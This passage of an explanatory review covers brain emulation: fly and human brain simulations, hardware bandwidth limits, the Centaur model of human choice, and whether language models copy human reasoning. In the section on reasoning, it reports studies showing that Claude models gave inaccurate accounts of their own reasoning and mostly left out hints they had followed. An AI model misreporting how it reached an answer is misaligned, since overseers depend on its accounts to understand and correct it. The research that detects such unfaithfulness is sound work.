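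According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists also asked how the brain model could control a body without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map that includes the cord is now available; Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in September for Google and its partners in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. Within days, people had posted videos of the virtual fly playing video games and controlling a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) looked into those whose source he could find, and most had no complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly playing Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and couldn't play others. Some projects had trained such flexible networks on top of the connectome that the connectome hardly mattered.

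### The mouse, the human and the cost of moving data

A model of the fly's brain fits on one graphics processor. For a simple model of the whole mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One B200 chip can do more than 20 times that much arithmetic, but holding the data would take four to seven chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each.

Bandwidth can be a far bigger problem than capacity. Brain simulations typically update every neuron and synapse each 0.1 milliseconds. If a program read through 1 to 2 terabytes that often, it would move at least 10^16 bytes a second, which would take 1,250 to 2,500 B200s. At one operation for each four-byte number, the arithmetic would need only two or three. (Even that is more arithmetic than the estimate of 10^14 allows, so the estimate must assume that most synapses need updating less often.)

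The best example of the problem for a human brain is a simulation by Wenlian Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. At the lowest firing rate they tried, 7 pulses a second, each processor handled at most about 370 million signals a second. Even at 100 FLOP per signal, the top of Carlsmith's range, that is under 1% of what Sandberg's graphics processor can do. The processors evidently spent most of their time on something other than this arithmetic. The team had to devise a way of dividing the simulated brain among the processors to reduce traffic between them.

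Hardware trends have made this worse. Zanichelli and colleagues give these rates for the past two decades:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 3.0-fold | 243-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |

At these rates, the arithmetic available for each byte from memory grows 23-fold in a decade, and the arithmetic available for each byte from another chip grows 45-fold. A language model can use much of this extra arithmetic by working on large matrices, but a faithful emulation mostly can't, because it does so few calculations on each synapse's data.

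Bandwidth therefore matters most for the most faithful copies, though it also depends on which details they keep. Modelling the currents inside a neuron in more detail adds a lot of arithmetic, but that work can stay on one chip. Keeping every individual connection, of which each neuron has a thousand or more, adds traffic. Replacing the connections with averages for groups of neurons avoids most of that traffic but loses the exact wiring.

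Event-driven programs, which update a synapse only when a pulse arrives, can keep the wiring with far less computation and traffic. Intel's Hala Point machine, built for this, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that the German company Sparxity installed a machine with 656,640 cores at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in November 2026. The company says the machine greatly reduces the energy used for machine learning. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and detailed models like Hodgkin–Huxley are hard to adapt because their voltages change continuously.

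### Too little computation or too little biology

A faster computer would not fix the fly model's failures, because the model would make the same mistakes about inhibition and neuropeptides at any speed.

| Animal | Neurons | Hardware for a simple model | Biological data still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Part of one chip | Chemical signals, behaviour of individual neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | One chip | Synapse strengths, chemical signals, internal states |
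| Mouse | 70 million | A small cluster | Nearly all of the wiring, and recordings from deep regions |
| Human | 86 billion | A very large cluster | Nearly everything at the level of single cells |

The human simulation had both problems. More bandwidth would have made it faster, but the team had estimated its connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so even a faster version wouldn't have reproduced a particular person's brain. After training on people's ratings of emotional pictures, the simulation predicted such ratings moderately well (a correlation of 0.66).

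The Blue Brain Project built a model of 4.2 million neurons in rat cortex. Researchers couldn't measure the wiring, so they inferred it by placing cells at realistic densities and connecting those that came close enough to touch. The model's activity resembled a real rat's in several tests, but many different combinations of settings can produce the same activity, so a match doesn't show that the wiring is right.

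More computation can help with missing data, since software now does most of the tracing that people once did by hand. It can't help much with recordings, because light scatters in brain tissue and microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers will have to learn the rules by which structure determines behaviour in small animals, then apply them to large brains. Their hardware estimates leave out lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation built to those estimates couldn't form new memories.

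### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

A model of human thought can learn from people's behavior without simulating neurons. In July 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published one such model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They converted 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and category-learning tasks, into plain text. The collection, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, in five days on a single graphics processor.

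Centaur predicted the choices of people it hadn't seen better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly every experiment. Its loss was lower by 0.13 on average, so it assigned about 14% more probability to the choice a person made. It also did well when the researchers changed an experiment's story or added a third option to a game with two. The untuned Llama model was about as good as the specialised models overall, which suggests that ordinary text contains a lot of information about how people choose.

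Critics replied that predicting a choice doesn't explain it. In many of the experiments, people tend to repeat their previous choices. If someone picks the same slot machine as last time on 90% of turns, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 90% of the time without using any information about rewards. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur understood its tasks by replacing the instructions with an order to always choose option J. It often still made the choices people had made under the original instructions. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven.

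The digit test is the stronger evidence of the two against Centaur as a model of the mind. A person forgets the eighth digit because of some limit in how memory works, and Centaur evidently has no such limit. It is a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, because it learned which answers people give in certain experiments, much as the weather networks learned what weather follows a given day's weather.

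Binz and colleagues found Centaur useful in looking for mechanisms. In one experiment on choosing between products, they used Centaur's accuracy to estimate how much there was to explain, and looked for choices that it predicted well and a simple theory got wrong. They used those cases to improve the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur while remaining short enough to understand.

### Is training on human text a form of emulation?

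Every large language model starts by imitating what people write, so it copies at least a function. It is harder to say whether it also copies a procedure. Textbooks and forums contain many worked solutions, and a model that learns to continue them has to learn which step comes next. Reasoning models then write out steps before answering, and these steps look a lot like the transcripts of people thinking aloud that Newell and Simon compared with their program.

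There is some evidence that the reasoning of these models resembles human thought. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave the same problems to people and to reasoning models. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, both within a type of problem and between types. The models also use the steps they write to solve problems, at least hard ones. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can use the text to carry out a long calculation. METR tested this in August 2025 by giving models hints too complicated to use without working them out. The models nearly always wrote down how they had used the hint.

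On easy problems, the text a model writes is a much worse guide to how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of its internal features estimated that the sum was about 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. In another Anthropic study, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

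The words a model writes before answering may not need to mean anything. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained a small transformer to write a row of dots before answering a number puzzle. With the dots, it solved hard cases that it couldn't solve when answering immediately. The dots held no information, but they gave the network more positions at which to compute.

People also explain themselves badly. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Most picked one on the right but said they had chosen it for its quality. So a wrong explanation doesn't distinguish a language model from a person. The experiment also suggests that human text can't teach a model the procedures people really use, because people often don't know them and so can't write them down.

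Training can also replace the steps a model learned from people. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model, by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it worked examples in that stage. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%, and its reasoning became hard to read, with languages mixed together. But R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a great deal of human reasoning. Language models probably copy human procedure at the level of written steps, but only loosely and only at first. Within each step, they use whatever methods worked in training.

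### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that copying how the brain learns, without copying a brain itself, would make AI vastly cheaper. He believes that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units that start out random. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. The same design produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

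Byrnes guesses that a system with this core could learn from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the training compute of 2022 language models. If Chinchilla represents those models, that is 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about ten weeks on an RTX 5090.

The brain's existence doesn't prove that as little computation as Byrnes estimates is enough. On Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in its first 25 years, slightly more than Chinchilla's training used. Even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the total is 13 times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes's estimate therefore depends on his own views about what the brain computes, which are much less certain than the fact that brains work.

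The brain is better evidence about how much data learning requires. By common estimates, a child hears around 100 million words by the age of 13, roughly one ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. The comparison leaves out what children see and touch, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. One change of algorithm, from LSTMs to transformers, has already altered the returns on computation.

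An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes answered that a million-dollar prize hadn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, which fits his point that important ideas can stay hidden for a long time. It fits less well with his prediction that language models would only ever be a helpful tool in the search for a new kind of AI, like a search engine or a software library. If current systems can find ideas that mathematicians missed for over 160 years, they might find a better learning algorithm too.

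Byrnes also expects that language models will never be able to found and run a large company by themselves, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay. METR's time horizons show that the models have improved a lot since he wrote it. This progress gives people less reason to assume that the present approach is about to stall, but it doesn't refute him, because a 27-hour software task is still much easier than building a company.

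### What else engineers might borrow

Olin-Ammentorp (2025) is more cautious in *More than MACs* (a MAC is a multiplication followed by an addition). He accepts that the brain no longer has a clear lead in energy per word. A brain uses 20 watts and people speak about 200 words a minute, which works out to 6 joules a word. Language models on current chips use less, but only by serving many users at once, which a brain doesn't need to do to be efficient.

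He attributes the difference largely to memory. From the number of synapses and how finely their strengths vary, he estimates that a brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes in the same place it computes. The largest of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. He also points out that a brain has no separate training stage and can use what it learns immediately. He therefore wants engineers to look for dense memory combined with processing and for ways to make systems learn while in use, and to leave faster multiplication to the chip companies.

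Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that critics compare this kind of research to gluing feathers to the wings of an aeroplane. He replies that aeroplanes never replaced carrier pigeons for delivering small packages, and that engineers had nothing to fill that role until drones. This is fair, but drones filled it without imitating birds' feathers. Ma and Patterson pursue the same goal without imitating neurons, by proposing stacked flash memory and processors placed next to memory. The brain's storage may also be a poor guide to what a machine needs. A language model with 140 gigabytes of parameters can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person, so much of the brain's capacity must go to other things, or to redundancy.

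Learning on the job is harder to dismiss, but it would be inefficient on present hardware. Chips serve many users efficiently because all of them share the same parameters. If a 70-billion-parameter model changed all its parameters to suit each user, the chip would have to fetch a different 140 gigabytes for each one. Centaur's training suggests a compromise, since it changed the model's behaviour a good deal by adding only 0.15% to the parameters. An addition of that size would take up about 0.2 gigabytes per user, and all users could still share the rest.
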